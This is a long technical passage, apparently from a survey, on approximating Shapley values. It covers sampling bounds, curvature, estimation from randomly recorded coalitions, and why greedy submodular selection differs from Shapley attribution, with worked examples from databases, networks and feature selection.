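The proof used supermodularity only to show that a player's largest contribution is at most n times its average. Any other reason for a limit on this ratio will do as well. Chan and colleagues call it the max-to-mean ratio Γ, taking the largest over all players. If contributions are never negative, the Chernoff bound gives a relative error of at most ε for all players with

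$$m \;\ge\; \frac{3\,\Gamma\,\ln(2n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

orders. Permutation sampling is therefore an FPRAS for every class of monotone games in which Γ is at most a polynomial in n, provided that one can evaluate v in polynomial time.

For some supermodular games, Γ is far below n. In the network game where a coalition is worth the total benefit of its internal links, a node contributes at most the total benefit of its own links. Its Shapley value is half of that, so Γ is 2 for a network of any size. With 100 nodes, a 10% error and a probability of 3/4, the formula gives about 4,000 orders instead of 200,000. But Chan and colleagues show that Γ can be exponentially large in a monotone game. With 20 players, it can reach 1,847,560 if a player adds value to only one coalition of 9 or 10 others.

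Γ can also be polynomial in games that are neither supermodular nor submodular, such as the matching games studied in *Shapley Meets Shapley* (Aziz and de Keijzer, 2013). The players are the nodes of a network with non-negative weights on its links. A coalition is worth the largest total weight of links that pair up its members, with each member in at most one pair. In a chain of three nodes a–b–c with links of weight 1, node a adds 0 on joining first, 1 on joining b, and 0 on joining b and c, since b can already pair with c. A player's contribution can therefore both rise and fall as the coalition grows. Aziz and de Keijzer prove that computing the exact Shapley values of matching games is #P-complete, even if all links have the same weight.

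A node in a matching game never contributes more than the weight w of its heaviest link. It contributes exactly w if the neighbour at the other end of that link joins first and the node joins second, which happens with probability 1/(n(n − 1)). Its Shapley value is therefore at least w/(n(n − 1)), so Γ is at most n(n − 1). Aziz and de Keijzer use this to prove that 4n²(n − 1)²/ε² random orders are enough to estimate one player's value within a relative error of ε, with a probability of 3/4. They bound E[X²], where X is the player's contribution in a random order, by the square of the largest contribution M. The bound E[X²] ≤ M·E[X] reduces the number of orders to 4n(n − 1)/ε². For 20 players and a 10% error, this is 152,000 orders instead of 58 million.

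Jimbo and Matsui use the same argument for their savings games, which also need not be supermodular or submodular. They show that when every link costs 0 or 1, a customer who contributes to the savings of any group also contributes when paired with some single partner. If the partner joins first and the customer second, the customer contributes 1, so its Shapley value is at least 1/(n(n − 1)). No contribution can exceed n, the most the customers could pay separately, so Γ is again polynomial. Their FPRAS also covers arbitrary non-negative link costs.

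### Database queries

*The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* applies Shapley values to databases. The players are facts (rows in a table), and a set of facts is worth 1 if it makes the answer to a yes-or-no query "yes". A conjunctive query asks whether the database contains a certain combination of facts, such as an author, a paper by that author and a citation count for the paper. Adding facts never turns a "yes" into a "no" for these queries, so the game is monotone. But computing exact Shapley values is intractable for many of them, including some with only three parts.

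Suppose the query has k parts. If a fact ever changes the answer, it does so as part of some combination of at most k facts. The fact contributes 1 if the others in the combination are the first to join and it comes directly after them. With m facts in the database, the probability of this is at least

$$\frac{(m-k)!}{m!} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)},$$

so every Shapley value is either 0 or at least this large. For a fixed query, k is a constant and the bound is polynomial in m. The authors conclude that the Shapley value has an FPRAS for every conjunctive query. The result extends to queries that ask for any one of several combinations, and to sums over the answers to a query, as long as the terms of the sum all have the same sign.

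A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical here. For a combination of three facts in a database of 1,000, the probability that a random order starts with the first two, in either order, followed by the third is 2/(1,000 × 999 × 998), or about 2 × 10^−9. Γ can therefore be as large as 500 million. For a 10% error with 95% confidence, the Chernoff formula then requires sampling about 550 billion orders for a single fact. With four parts in the query, the number would be several hundred times larger.

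The guarantee depends on both monotonicity and a polynomial Γ. *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (2019) shows that it does not extend to queries with negation, such as whether some author has no retracted papers. With negation, a new fact can turn a "yes" into a "no", so the game is no longer monotone.

Γ is the obstacle for queries that look for paths in a network. Suppose the facts are flights, and the query asks whether one can get from one given airport to another. If the query allows at most two stops, a route consists of at most three flights, so the argument for conjunctive queries applies. If it allows any number of stops, a flight may matter only as part of a very long route, and its value can be exponentially small. *The Complexity of the Shapley Value for Regular Path Queries* proves that there is an FPRAS if a query (without redundant parts) allows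 only finitely many patterns of path, and that if it allows infinitely many, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any relative error unless NP-complete problems have fast randomized algorithms. The games are monotone in both cases, since adding a flight never removes a route.

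## Curvature, and estimation from coalitions one cannot choose

In a monotone submodular game, a player's contributions shrink as the coalition grows, and the curvature of the game limits how far they can shrink. If the curvature is low, two queries per player are enough for a rough estimate of every Shapley value. A list of randomly recorded coalitions can then give an equally good estimate without any queries. If the curvature is at its maximum, such a list may reveal almost nothing about the Shapley values, even when they are easy to approximate with queries.

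### How far contributions can shrink

Player i contributes v({i}) on joining first and v(N) − v(N \ {i}) on joining last. The curvature κ is the largest fraction that any player loses between the two:

$$\kappa = 1 - \min_{i}\; \frac{v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})}{v(\{i\})}.$$

In a monotone submodular game, players who are worth nothing alone never contribute anything, so one can leave them out. In an additive game, no player's contribution shrinks as others join, and κ is 0. In a 20-player game where a coalition is worth the square root of its size, the first player to join adds 1 and the last adds 0.11, so κ is 0.89. Iyer, Jegelka and Bilmes (2013), in *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions*, note that 2n + 1 queries determine the curvature, one for the full group and two for each player.

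Curvature limits every contribution, not only the last. As *Maximizing a Submodular Function with Bounded Curvature under an Unknown Knapsack Constraint* (2022) shows in a short lemma, diminishing returns give

$$(1-\kappa)\,v(\{i\}) \;\le\; v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) \;\le\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

for every coalition S without i. No contribution exceeds v({i}) either. The Shapley value is an average of contributions, so

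$$(1-\kappa)\,v(\{i\}) \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; v(\{i\}).$$

The geometric mean of the two limits, √(1−κ)·v({i}), differs from each by a factor of 1/√(1−κ), so it is within that factor of the Shapley value. For a player with v({i}) = 4 in a game with curvature 0.5, the Shapley value lies between 2 and 4, so the estimate of 2.83 is at most 41% too high or 29% too low.

A Shapley value can lie close to either end of the interval. Suppose there are 100 players and every nonempty coalition S is worth 2|S| + 2. The first player to join adds 4 and everyone else adds 2, so each Shapley value is 2.02. Now suppose instead that each coalition S is worth 4|S|, except the full group, which is worth 398. The last player to join adds 2 and everyone else adds 4, so each Shapley value is 3.98. A player's first and last contributions are 4 and 2 in both games, so these two numbers alone cannot narrow the interval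 much further.

This estimate is deterministic, and for a given curvature its guarantee does not weaken as the number of players grows, unlike the guarantee for v({i})/√n. Low curvature also reduces the number of samples that permutation sampling needs. A player's largest contribution is at most 1/(1−κ) times its Shapley value, so when κ is 0.5 the max-to-mean ratio Γ is at most 2, which is as low as in the network game where a coalition's value comes from the links between its members.

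Duplicate features make the bound useless. In the game of A, B and C, player A adds nothing on joining last, so the curvature is 1 and the geometric mean for A is 0, although its Shapley value is 3. One pair of duplicates is enough to give the whole game a curvature of 1, because the definition takes the worst player. It is therefore better to use each player's own first and last contributions, which are among the 2n + 1 queries anyway. They still give the exact value for C, which has no duplicate. (How often feature-attribution games have low curvature is a separate question.)

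Without monotonicity, the last contribution can be negative, and the lower limit is then not useful. *Curvature Beyond Positivity* (2026) extends curvature to non-monotone submodular functions, but uses it to analyse the search for a best coalition. For Shapley values, the centre of a star in the cut game is still a counterexample to any relative guarantee of this kind, because its contributions cancel out.

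### Records instead of queries

All these estimates require the worth of coalitions that the algorithm chooses. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, study what is possible when the algorithm receives only a list of pairs (S, v(S)), where each coalition S is drawn independently at random. Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, introduced this setting to predict the worth of unseen coalitions and to find stable ways of dividing a total.

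One example in *Statistical Cost Sharing* is battery use on a phone. The players are apps, a coalition is the set of apps running during some period, and its worth is the power they use. Two apps that need the phone's location at the same time can share one GPS reading, so they use less power together than separately. A log may contain thousands of periods, but it doesn't record the power use of combinations that never ran. The paper also mentions neural networks. One can run a network on any subset of its features, but the results may be misleading because networks often perform badly on inputs unlike their training data.

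Balkanski and colleagues aim for a weaker guarantee than an FPRAS provides. Values of at least 1/p(n), for some polynomial p, must be correct to within a fixed factor, while for smaller values the additive error need only tend to 0 as n grows.

### Why random coalitions are the wrong size

Suppose each of 100 players is present in a record with probability 1/2, independently of the others. All coalitions are then equally likely, but their sizes cluster around the average of 50, with a standard deviation of 5. 96% of records have between 40 and 60 members, and fewer than one in a million has at most 25 members or at least 75.

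The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same weight, so about half of the average comes from coalitions with at most 25 or at least 75 members. A log of 100,000 records will probably contain none of these. Permutation sampling also requires the worth of one player alone, and a given single-player coalition appears in a given record with probability 2^−100.

Reweighting the records corrects this on average. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) uses an estimator that multiplies each recorded worth by its coefficient in the Shapley formula and divides by the probability of recording that coalition. The estimated shares always add up to v(N), which the method takes as known. But with 100 players, a coalition of 50 that includes player i gets a relative weight of 0.25 in the estimate for i, while the coalition of i alone gets 1.3 × 10^28. The estimate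 is unbiased only because of enormous corrections in runs that will never happen in practice.

The difficulty disappears if one can choose the distribution. Balkanski and colleagues define the Shapley distribution. To sample from it, one picks a size from 0 to n with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. To estimate player i's Shapley value, one averages the worths of the sampled coalitions of each size, separately for those with and without i, as in stratified sampling without marginal contributions. One then adds up each set of averages and divides the difference between the two sums by n. (Their formula omits the division by n, which *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) includes.) They prove that polynomially many records are enough to estimate, to within any fixed percentage, the Shapley values that are not too small.

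Reweighting also works well under this distribution. With 100 players, a coalition of k members that includes i gets a weight of 101/k, which ranges only from about 1 to 101. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) proves that the variance grows only as log n. If no worth exceeds 1 in absolute value, its bound gives a standard error of about 0.01 with 100 players and 100,000 sampled coalitions. Equal probabilities are not quite the best choice. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* evaluates all coalitions of size 0, 1, n − 1 and n, and draws the other sizes s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n−s)), so with 100 players, size 2 is about 3.6 times as likely as size 50.

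### The difference between two averages

For records that are already fixed, Balkanski and colleagues start with a simpler estimate, which is the average worth of the coalitions that include player i minus the average worth of those that don't. If players appear independently, the other players' contributions are the same on average in both groups, and the difference converges to i's average contribution to a random coalition. In an additive game, this average contribution equals i's Shapley value.

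Estimation can still take many records, because a coalition's worth also depends on the other players in it. If 100 players each add exactly 1, the standard error is about 10/√m for m records. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 9,900 records, whereas a single query for v({i}) would give the answer.

When all coalitions are equally likely, the difference converges to the Banzhaf value, which weights them equally. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) uses the difference to estimate that value, and proves that no distribution over coalitions would make it equal to the Shapley value in every game. Coalitions of k players would need a total probability proportional to 1/k to be weighted correctly for their members, and to 1/(n − k) for everyone else. No distribution does both once there are three or more players. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) explains that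 an estimator that uses every record for every player must therefore depend on more than whether the player is in the coalition. Averaging separately by size, as above, is one way to do this.

### From the Banzhaf value to the Shapley value

For submodular games, curvature limits how far apart the two values can be. Let a_k be player i's average contribution to a random coalition of k other players. The Shapley value is the plain average of a_0, a_1, …, a_{n−1}.

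These averages never rise with k. Removing a random player from a random coalition of k + 1 players leaves a random coalition of k players, and by diminishing returns i adds at least as much to the smaller coalition as to the larger one.

Let β be the Banzhaf value. Nearly all coalitions have close to n/2 members, so for large n, β is approximately at the midpoint of this declining sequence. The terms for small coalitions are then at least β, and the terms for large ones are at most β. Curvature supplies the missing limits. No term can exceed β/(1−κ) or fall below (1−κ)β, since any two contributions of the same player differ by at most a factor of 1/(1−κ). Averaging the two halves gives, up to an error that vanishes as n grows,

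$$\tfrac12\beta + \tfrac12(1-\kappa)\beta \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \tfrac12\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\kappa} + \tfrac12\beta.$$

The upper limit is 1/(1−κ) times the lower one, so their geometric mean is again within a factor of 1/√(1−κ) of the Shapley value. It equals

$$\frac{2-\kappa}{2\sqrt{1-\kappa}}\;\beta,$$

and Balkanski and colleagues use this as their estimate, with the difference of averages in place of β. If κ is 0.5 and the difference is 3, the Shapley value lies between 2.25 and 4.5, and the estimate is 3.18. The possible error is a factor of 1.41, as it was with two queries per player. At a curvature of 0.9 it is a factor of 3.2, and at 0.99 a factor of 10.

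The rescaling requires knowing κ, or at least an upper limit on it. One cannot learn κ from random records, because it depends on coalitions of 1, n − 1 and n players. Someone who doesn't know κ can use the unscaled difference of averages. The worst error then rises only from a factor of 1.41 to 1.5 for κ = 0.5, but from 3.2 to 5.5 for κ = 0.9.

If the players have different probabilities of appearing in a record, Balkanski and colleagues prove only that the unscaled difference is within a factor of 1/(1−κ), or 2 for a curvature of 0.5. But their argument for the better factor does not depend on the probability being 1/2. If every player appears with the same probability q, coalitions cluster around size qn, and the limits on the Shapley value become

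$$\bigl(1-(1-q)\kappa\bigr)\beta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-(1-q)\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,\beta,$$

where β now stands for the average contribution under the new distribution. Their ratio is still 1/(1−κ), so a suitably rescaled estimate is again within a factor of 1/√(1−κ).

### Why the factor cannot be improved

No algorithm can do better from uniformly random coalitions, however long it runs, if the number of records is polynomial in n. Balkanski and colleagues prove this with two games that look the same in the records. For a curvature of 0.5 and a large number of players, one special player makes these contributions:

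| Size of the coalition joined | High-value game | Low-value game |
|---|---|---|
| Well below n/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Close to n/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Well above n/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.375 |

In the low-value game, the other players add slightly more to small coalitions, which makes up for the special player's smaller contribution. Every coalition of close to n/2 players then has the same worth in both games. The probability that a record contains a coalition of any other size shrinks exponentially with n, so polynomially many records are almost certain to be identical in the two games. An algorithm therefore has to give the same answer for both, and the best single answer, 0.53, is wrong by a factor of 1.41 in each.

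A single query would tell the games apart, because the special player alone is worth 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The geometric mean of that player's first and last contributions would be 0.71 in the first game and 0.35 in the second, each within 6% of the true value. The two methods have the same worst-case guarantee, but the games that are hardest for one are easy for the other.

### Two games with identical records

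When the curvature κ is 1, the factor 1/√(1−κ) is infinite, and Balkanski and colleagues prove that no finite factor is possible. Their examples are coverage functions, a standard type of monotone submodular game. Each player covers certain items, and a coalition is worth the total weight of the items that at least one of its members covers.

Divide 100 players into two halves, Red and Blue. There are two items, with weights 1 and 100. In one game, every Red player covers the light item and every Blue player covers the heavy one; the other game swaps the items. A coalition with members from both halves is worth 101 in either game. A random coalition has no members from one of the halves with probability 2 × 2^−50, so the chance that a million records include such a coalition is about two in a billion. If they include none, every record has the value 101, and the difference of averages is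 0 for every player.

The players who cover an item are interchangeable, so they share its weight equally. A Red player's Shapley value is therefore 1/50 = 0.02 in one game and 100/50 = 2 in the other. Any single estimate of this value is wrong by a factor of at least 10 in one of the games, and increasing the larger weight makes this factor arbitrarily large. Dividing the total weight of 101 equally gives each player 1.01, which is about 50 times too much for half of them.

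These games are nevertheless easy to learn in the usual sense. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, cite a result that polynomially many records from any distribution are enough to learn a coverage function. Learning means predicting the worth of most new coalitions from the same distribution to within a small percentage. In the example, a rule that always predicts 101 achieves this almost perfectly. But the Shapley value depends on how much the worth changes when the first member of each half joins, and the rule is wrong about the small coalitions in which that happens.

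The games are also easy with queries. Querying the worth of one Red player alone identifies the game, and permutation sampling has a relative guarantee for every coverage function. The same monotone submodular games therefore have an FPRAS with queries but no guarantee from uniformly random records, so access to well-chosen coalitions matters as well as submodularity.

Additional assumptions about the game can partly make up for the missing worths. *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games* (2024) describes how the known worths and an assumed property together restrict the unknown worths. In the example, however, the same player's value could still be either 0.02 or 2, even if we assume that the game is monotone and submodular.

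More detailed records would help more. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) gets around a similar impossibility result, for finding the best coalition, by proposing samples that also include information about the coverage function's structure. Suppose a phone's log listed which sensors each app had used and how much power each sensor drew. Dividing each sensor's power equally among the apps that use it would then give the exact Shapley values, provided the total power is a coverage function over those sensors.

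Other ways of dividing a total are easier to find from records. A division of costs is in the core if no coalition pays more than it would cost on its own. Balkanski and colleagues prove that, for any game with a nonempty core, a number of records proportional to n is enough to find a division that meets this condition for most new coalitions from the same distribution. One can check the condition on each record separately. For example, charging everyone 1.01 meets it on every record of 101, since even 100 players would pay only 101. Jha and Zick (2019), in *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts*, note that games with identical samples can have different solutions, so even a perfect fit to the data may not determine the answer. The Shapley value is especially prone to this problem because it has no test that applies to one coalition at a time.

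### A value defined by the data

Balkanski and colleagues also propose replacing the Shapley value with one that records can always estimate. Their data-dependent value divides the worth of each coalition equally among its members and averages the result over the distribution of records:

$$\phi_i^{D} = \sum_{S \ni i} \Pr(S)\,\frac{v(S)}{|S|}.$$

To estimate it, one adds up v(S)/|S| over the records that include player i and divides by the total number of records. By Hoeffding's inequality, polynomially many records give any fixed additive error, for any distribution and any game whose worths have a polynomial upper limit. The value is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which they adapted from those for the Shapley value:

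| Axiom | Shapley value | Data-dependent value |
|---|---|---|
| Balance (efficiency) | Shares add up to v(N) | Shares add up to the average worth of a random record |
| Symmetry | Equal shares for players who contribute the same to every coalition | Equal shares for players who always appear together |
| Zero element (dummy) | Nothing for a player who never adds anything | Nothing for a player who never appears |
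| Additivity | Shares add up across games | Shares average across mixtures of distributions |

If only one coalition occurs, the first three axioms require an equal division among its members. Every distribution is a mixture of such cases, so the additivity axiom then determines the division for every distribution.

All four axioms change, and the resulting values can be very different from Shapley values. In the game of A, B and C with all eight coalitions equally likely, each player gets 2.17, although C has a higher Shapley value than the two duplicates. Suppose one player is worth 6 and another never adds anything. Their Shapley values are 6 and 0, but with all four coalitions equally likely, their data-dependent values are 2.25 and 0.75. An app that used no power would still be assigned some of the power used by whatever was running at the same time. In the Red and Blue games, every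 player gets about 1.01 whichever half covers the heavy item, so the value is easy to estimate there.

NIPS's published reviews of *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) include similar objections. One reviewer considered the value "tailored to be easy to approximate" and doubted that it was still fair or gave players a reason to take part. Another objected that the symmetry and zero-element axioms have no connection to the cost function, and suggested alternatives such as giving nothing to a player who adds nothing to at least half of the random coalitions. This reviewer later accepted that the room for alternatives was limited. The suggested axiom, for example, conflicts with the balance axiom in the Red and Blue games, where every player adds nothing to almost every random coalition. It would give everyone 0, but the balance axiom requires the shares to add up to about 101.

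## Why greedy methods do not approximate Shapley values

The best-known result about submodular functions is that a simple greedy algorithm can choose k players whose coalition is worth at least 63% as much as the best coalition of that size. The algorithm needs far fewer queries than random sampling, but its guarantee covers only the worth of the chosen coalition. It does not limit the error in using the gain from adding each player as an estimate of that player's Shapley value.

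### The 63% guarantee

The greedy algorithm starts with the empty coalition and repeatedly adds the player who increases its worth the most, until it has k players. Suppose it has reached a coalition S in a monotone submodular game, and the best coalition of k players is worth OPT. Adding all k of those players to S would raise its worth to at least OPT. By diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least the shortfall, OPT − v(S), so one of them alone closes at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the shortfall, and after k steps

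$$v(S) \;\ge\; \left[1-\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^k\right]\mathrm{OPT} \;\ge\; \left(1-\tfrac1e\right)\mathrm{OPT} \approx 0.63\,\mathrm{OPT}.$$

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that the greedy guarantee is 75% for two players and 65% for ten. According to *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on 63% in general unless P = NP, but low curvature κ raises the guarantee to (1 − e^(−κ))/κ, which is 79% for κ = 0.5.

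More computation improves the greedy guarantee slightly. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) try every possible set of q starting players and complete each one greedily. With q = 1 and k = 10, this raises the guarantee from 65.1% to 68.8% and multiplies the work by about n. They prove that no algorithm with the same order of computation can guarantee more.

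### Credit from a single order

If the greedy algorithm continues until every player has joined, it produces an order and a gain for each player. In the game of A, B and C, A and B tie for first place with a gain of 6 each. Suppose A goes first. C then adds 4, and B adds nothing. The gains of A, B and C are 6, 0 and 4, but their Shapley values are 3, 3 and 4.

A's gain is twice its Shapley value, while B's gain is zero, a 100% underestimate. With 100 duplicates instead of two, one would get 100 times its Shapley value and the other 99 would get nothing. The relative error therefore grows without limit as the number of duplicates increases, even in a class of games for which permutation sampling is an FPRAS.

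Breaking ties at random and averaging over many runs would give 3, 3 and 4 here, but only because the tie is exact. If A also supplies something worth 0.01 that B lacks, A always goes first and gets 6.01 while B gets 0, although their Shapley values are 3.01 and 3.

The greedy gain is a player's contribution in one of the orders that the Shapley value averages over. If the curvature κ is below 1, the gain and the Shapley value differ by at most a factor of 1/(1 − κ), but the same bound holds for any order. The estimate from a player's contributions when joining first and when joining last has a better guarantee.

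### Stable divisions of a cost

Single-order credit does have a useful property when v measures a cost. Balkanski and colleagues note that if v is submodular, charging each player what it adds in any one order gives a division in the core, so no coalition pays more than it would cost on its own. When a member of a coalition S joins, any outsiders already present can only reduce what it adds, so the members of S together pay at most v(S).

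Suppose apps A and B share a GPS reading that uses 6 units of power, and app C uses 4 units for something else. The core contains every division that assigns 4 units to C and splits the other 6 between A and B in any proportion, including 6 to A and 0 to B. The Shapley value is also in the core, because it is an average of single-order divisions, and it splits the 6 equally. Being in the core only means that no coalition is assigned more power than it would use alone, which doesn't determine how apps that share a reading should divide the power it uses.

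The argument doesn't apply to gains. For a division of gains to be in the core, each player must receive at least what it is worth alone. A, B and C are worth 6, 6 and 4 alone, which adds up to 16, but there is only 10 to divide, so no division is in the core.

### Choosing the players with the highest values

Conversely, the players with the highest Shapley values may not form a good coalition. Let A and B be duplicates worth 10 instead of 6, so that v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 10, and let C still add 4 to any coalition. The Shapley values of A, B and C are 5, 5 and 4. The top two players, A and B, are worth 10 together, while the greedy algorithm picks one of them and then C, for a worth of 14.

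The loss can be much larger. Suppose 100 features form ten groups of ten duplicates. One group supplies information worth 10.1, each of the others supplies information worth 10, and these amounts add up across groups. Each feature in the first group has a Shapley value of 1.01, and every other feature has a Shapley value of 1.00. The top ten features by Shapley value are therefore ten copies of the same feature, worth 10.1 together. The greedy algorithm selects one feature from each group, for a total worth of 100.1.

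Better estimates of the Shapley values would not help find the best pair. An additive game in which A, B and C are worth 5, 5 and 4 has the same Shapley values as the game with duplicates but a different best pair, A and B. No rule that uses only the Shapley values can choose the best pair in both games. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for arbitrary games, since n Shapley values cannot determine 2^n worths. It discusses the common practice of selecting training examples by Shapley value, which sometimes does no better than random selection, partly because duplicated examples can all have high values.

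Low curvature limits the damage. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, prove that in a monotone submodular game the k players with the highest Shapley values are worth at least (1 − κ)² times the best coalition of k players. The core property gives a stronger bound. If S is the chosen coalition and O is the best one, then

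$$v(S) \;\ge\; \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i \;\ge\; \sum_{i\in O}\phi_i \;\ge\; (1-\kappa)\sum_{i\in O}v(\{i\}) \;\ge\; (1-\kappa)\,v(O).$$

For κ = 0.5, this raises the guarantee from 25% to 50%, while the greedy algorithm's guarantee is 79%. With exact duplicates, κ is 1, and the original and improved guarantees are both zero.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) describes attribution and selection as different scientific questions. In its example, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome is X₃ plus noise. Individually, the three features explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the outcome's variance, and X₃ makes the other two redundant. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so the redundant features receive substantial credit. The greedy gains are 0, 0 and 3, which is the right answer for someone who wants the smallest sufficient set of features.

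Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the average contribution with the minimum, which gives 0, 0 and 1 here and correctly singles out X₃. Duplicates are also a problem for this method. In the game of A, B and C, the minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 4, so it would discard both A and B and lose the 6 they supply. The method defines redundancy one feature at a time, and it identifies the smallest sufficient set only if that set is unique.

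Other selection methods keep the Shapley values but correct for overlap. *Unsupervised Features Ranking via Coalitional Game Theory for Categorical Data* (2022) repeatedly picks the remaining feature with the highest Shapley value, excluding features whose correlation with those already chosen exceeds a threshold. The user has to set this threshold to suit the dataset. Tian and colleagues instead compute separate Shapley values for parts of the task, such as the correct prediction of a single validation example. For each part, they add up the values of the selected data and apply a concave function to the sum, so that additional value counts for less where the sum is already high. If the values are non-negative, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach 63% of the maximum of the resulting objective. This guarantee does not extend to the model's accuracy, which the objective only approximates.

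### Exclusive-or and the first step

Greedy selection needs diminishing returns. *Competition analysis on the over-the-counter credit default swap market* (Abraham, 2020) shows that information does not always have them, using the exclusive-or of two random bits, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Knowing either bit alone does not help predict the result, but knowing both determines it.

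Suppose A and B are the two bits, knowing the result is worth 10, and an unrelated feature C adds 1 to any coalition. The best pair is A and B, worth 10. But at the first step A and B each add 0, so the greedy algorithm takes C. Either bit then adds 0, and the chosen pair is worth 1. Moving C's contribution closer to 0 makes the value of the greedy pair an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum.

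The Shapley values are 5 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C, so here the top two players do form the best pair. The game is also monotone and supermodular, so permutation sampling has a relative guarantee for the Shapley values, although greedy selection has no guarantee for the worth. The greedy gains are again far from the Shapley values. If the algorithm adds A and then B after C, the gains are 0 for A, 10 for B and 1 for C.

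The greedy guarantee weakens gradually as a game departs from submodularity. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) gives a guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ), where the submodularity ratio γ compares the players' separate gains with their joint gain. A ratio of 1 gives the usual 63%, and a ratio of 0.5 gives 39%. In the exclusive-or game, the separate gains of A and B are 0 and their joint gain is 10, so γ is 0 and there is no guarantee.

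### Top-k Shapley values

Abraham nevertheless uses greedy gains to divide credit, under the name "top-k Shapley values". The algorithm compares n players at the first step, n − 1 at the second, and so on, which makes n(n + 1)/2 evaluations. For 100 players that is 5,050 evaluations, whereas sampling needs 20 million to guarantee all the Shapley values to within 10%.

The rule replaces Shapley's additivity axiom with a new condition, top-k efficiency. For every k, the k largest shares should add up to the worth of the best coalition of k players. Few games allow this exactly, so Abraham requires only 63% of that worth. In a monotone submodular game, greedy gains never increase from one step to the next, so the k largest shares are the first k gains. The relaxed condition then follows from the greedy guarantee.

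Abraham's theorem also states that the rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom. The rule does not satisfy symmetry, because it breaks ties arbitrarily and gives 6 to A and 0 to B, even though they are duplicates. Breaking ties differently would not make the theorem correct, because in a game with just two duplicates, symmetry and efficiency require each to receive half of the total, while the relaxed condition requires one of them to receive at least 63%.

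Abraham applied the rule to trades between dealers in credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. The worth of a set of features was how much it improved predictions of which counterparty a dealer would choose. The choosing dealer's identity received 0.858, the product 0.143, and none of the other seven features more than 0.023. The fifth feature's gain was larger than the fourth's (0.023 against 0.010), and two gains were negative. Neither result is possible in a monotone submodular game. Abraham attributes both to noisy estimates, but acknowledges that the theoretical guarantees generally don't hold for this application.

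Top-k identification is a different problem, which Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) define in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* as finding the k players with the highest true Shapley values. In the game with values of 5, 5 and 4, the correct answer for k = 2 is A and B, whatever they are worth together. In the paper's experiments, the methods that estimated all the values most accurately were not always the best at identifying the top k.

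### When the worth itself comes from a greedy algorithm

A greedy algorithm can also be part of the game's definition. In the knapsack games of Bhagat and colleagues, finding the heaviest set of members that fits into the bin is itself hard, so they also study a game in which a greedy packing rule determines the worth. The rule packs members in decreasing order of weight per unit of length and stops at the first one that doesn't fit. If the heaviest single member outweighs all the packed members together, the rule takes that member instead. The resulting worth is always at least half of the optimum.

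Bhagat and colleagues prove that the Shapley values of the greedy game can be computed exactly in pseudo-polynomial time. Their bound grows as the eighth power of the number of players and the fifth power of both the bin size and the maximum worth, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

These are exact values for a different game, and they can be far from the original ones. Suppose the bin has length 100, player P has length 1 and weight 2, and players Q and R each have length 50 and weight 50. Q and R fill the bin exactly and are worth 100. When P joins them, the greedy rule packs P first, then Q, and then has no room for R, so the worth falls to 52. The Shapley values in the two games are:

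| Player | Optimal packing | Greedy packing |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.3 | −14.7 |
| Q | 49.3 | 33.3 |
| R | 49.3 | 33.3 |

The greedy worth is always within a factor of two of the true worth, but the Shapley value it gives P has the wrong sign, because a Shapley value depends on differences between worths. Bhagat and colleagues prove that if every worth is too low by at most α, no Shapley value is off by more than α. In this example α is 48, so the bound is too loose to be useful for P.

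### Influential people in a network

Shapley values and greedy selection are also both used in influence maximization, where a company might want to give a product to k people so that word of mouth reaches as many others as possible. The players are the nodes of a social network, and a coalition's worth is the expected number of nodes that become active if its members start active. In the standard models this game is monotone and submodular, so the greedy guarantee applies if one can estimate the worths accurately.

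Narayanam and Narahari (2010), in *A shapley value-based approach to discover influential nodes in social networks*, propose choosing the starting nodes by Shapley value instead. They rank the nodes by Shapley values estimated with permutation sampling. The highest-ranked nodes may be clustered together, so the method also spreads its choices over the network, as Narayanam (2009) explains in slides on an earlier version, *Determining Top-k Nodes in Social Networks using Shapley Value*. In an example with 15 nodes, two starting nodes chosen this way activate 7 nodes, compared with 8 for the greedy algorithm. The two methods tie for every other number of starting nodes.

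The evidence for such heuristics is experimental. Adamczewski, Matejczyk and Michalak considered the earlier tests very preliminary and ran their own in *How good is the Shapley value-based approach to the influence maximization problem?* (2014). A greedy method found the best starting nodes on every dataset, and a heuristic using Shapley values came close. Another of their heuristics takes the node with the highest value, removes its neighbours from consideration and lowers the values of the nodes that could have influenced them.

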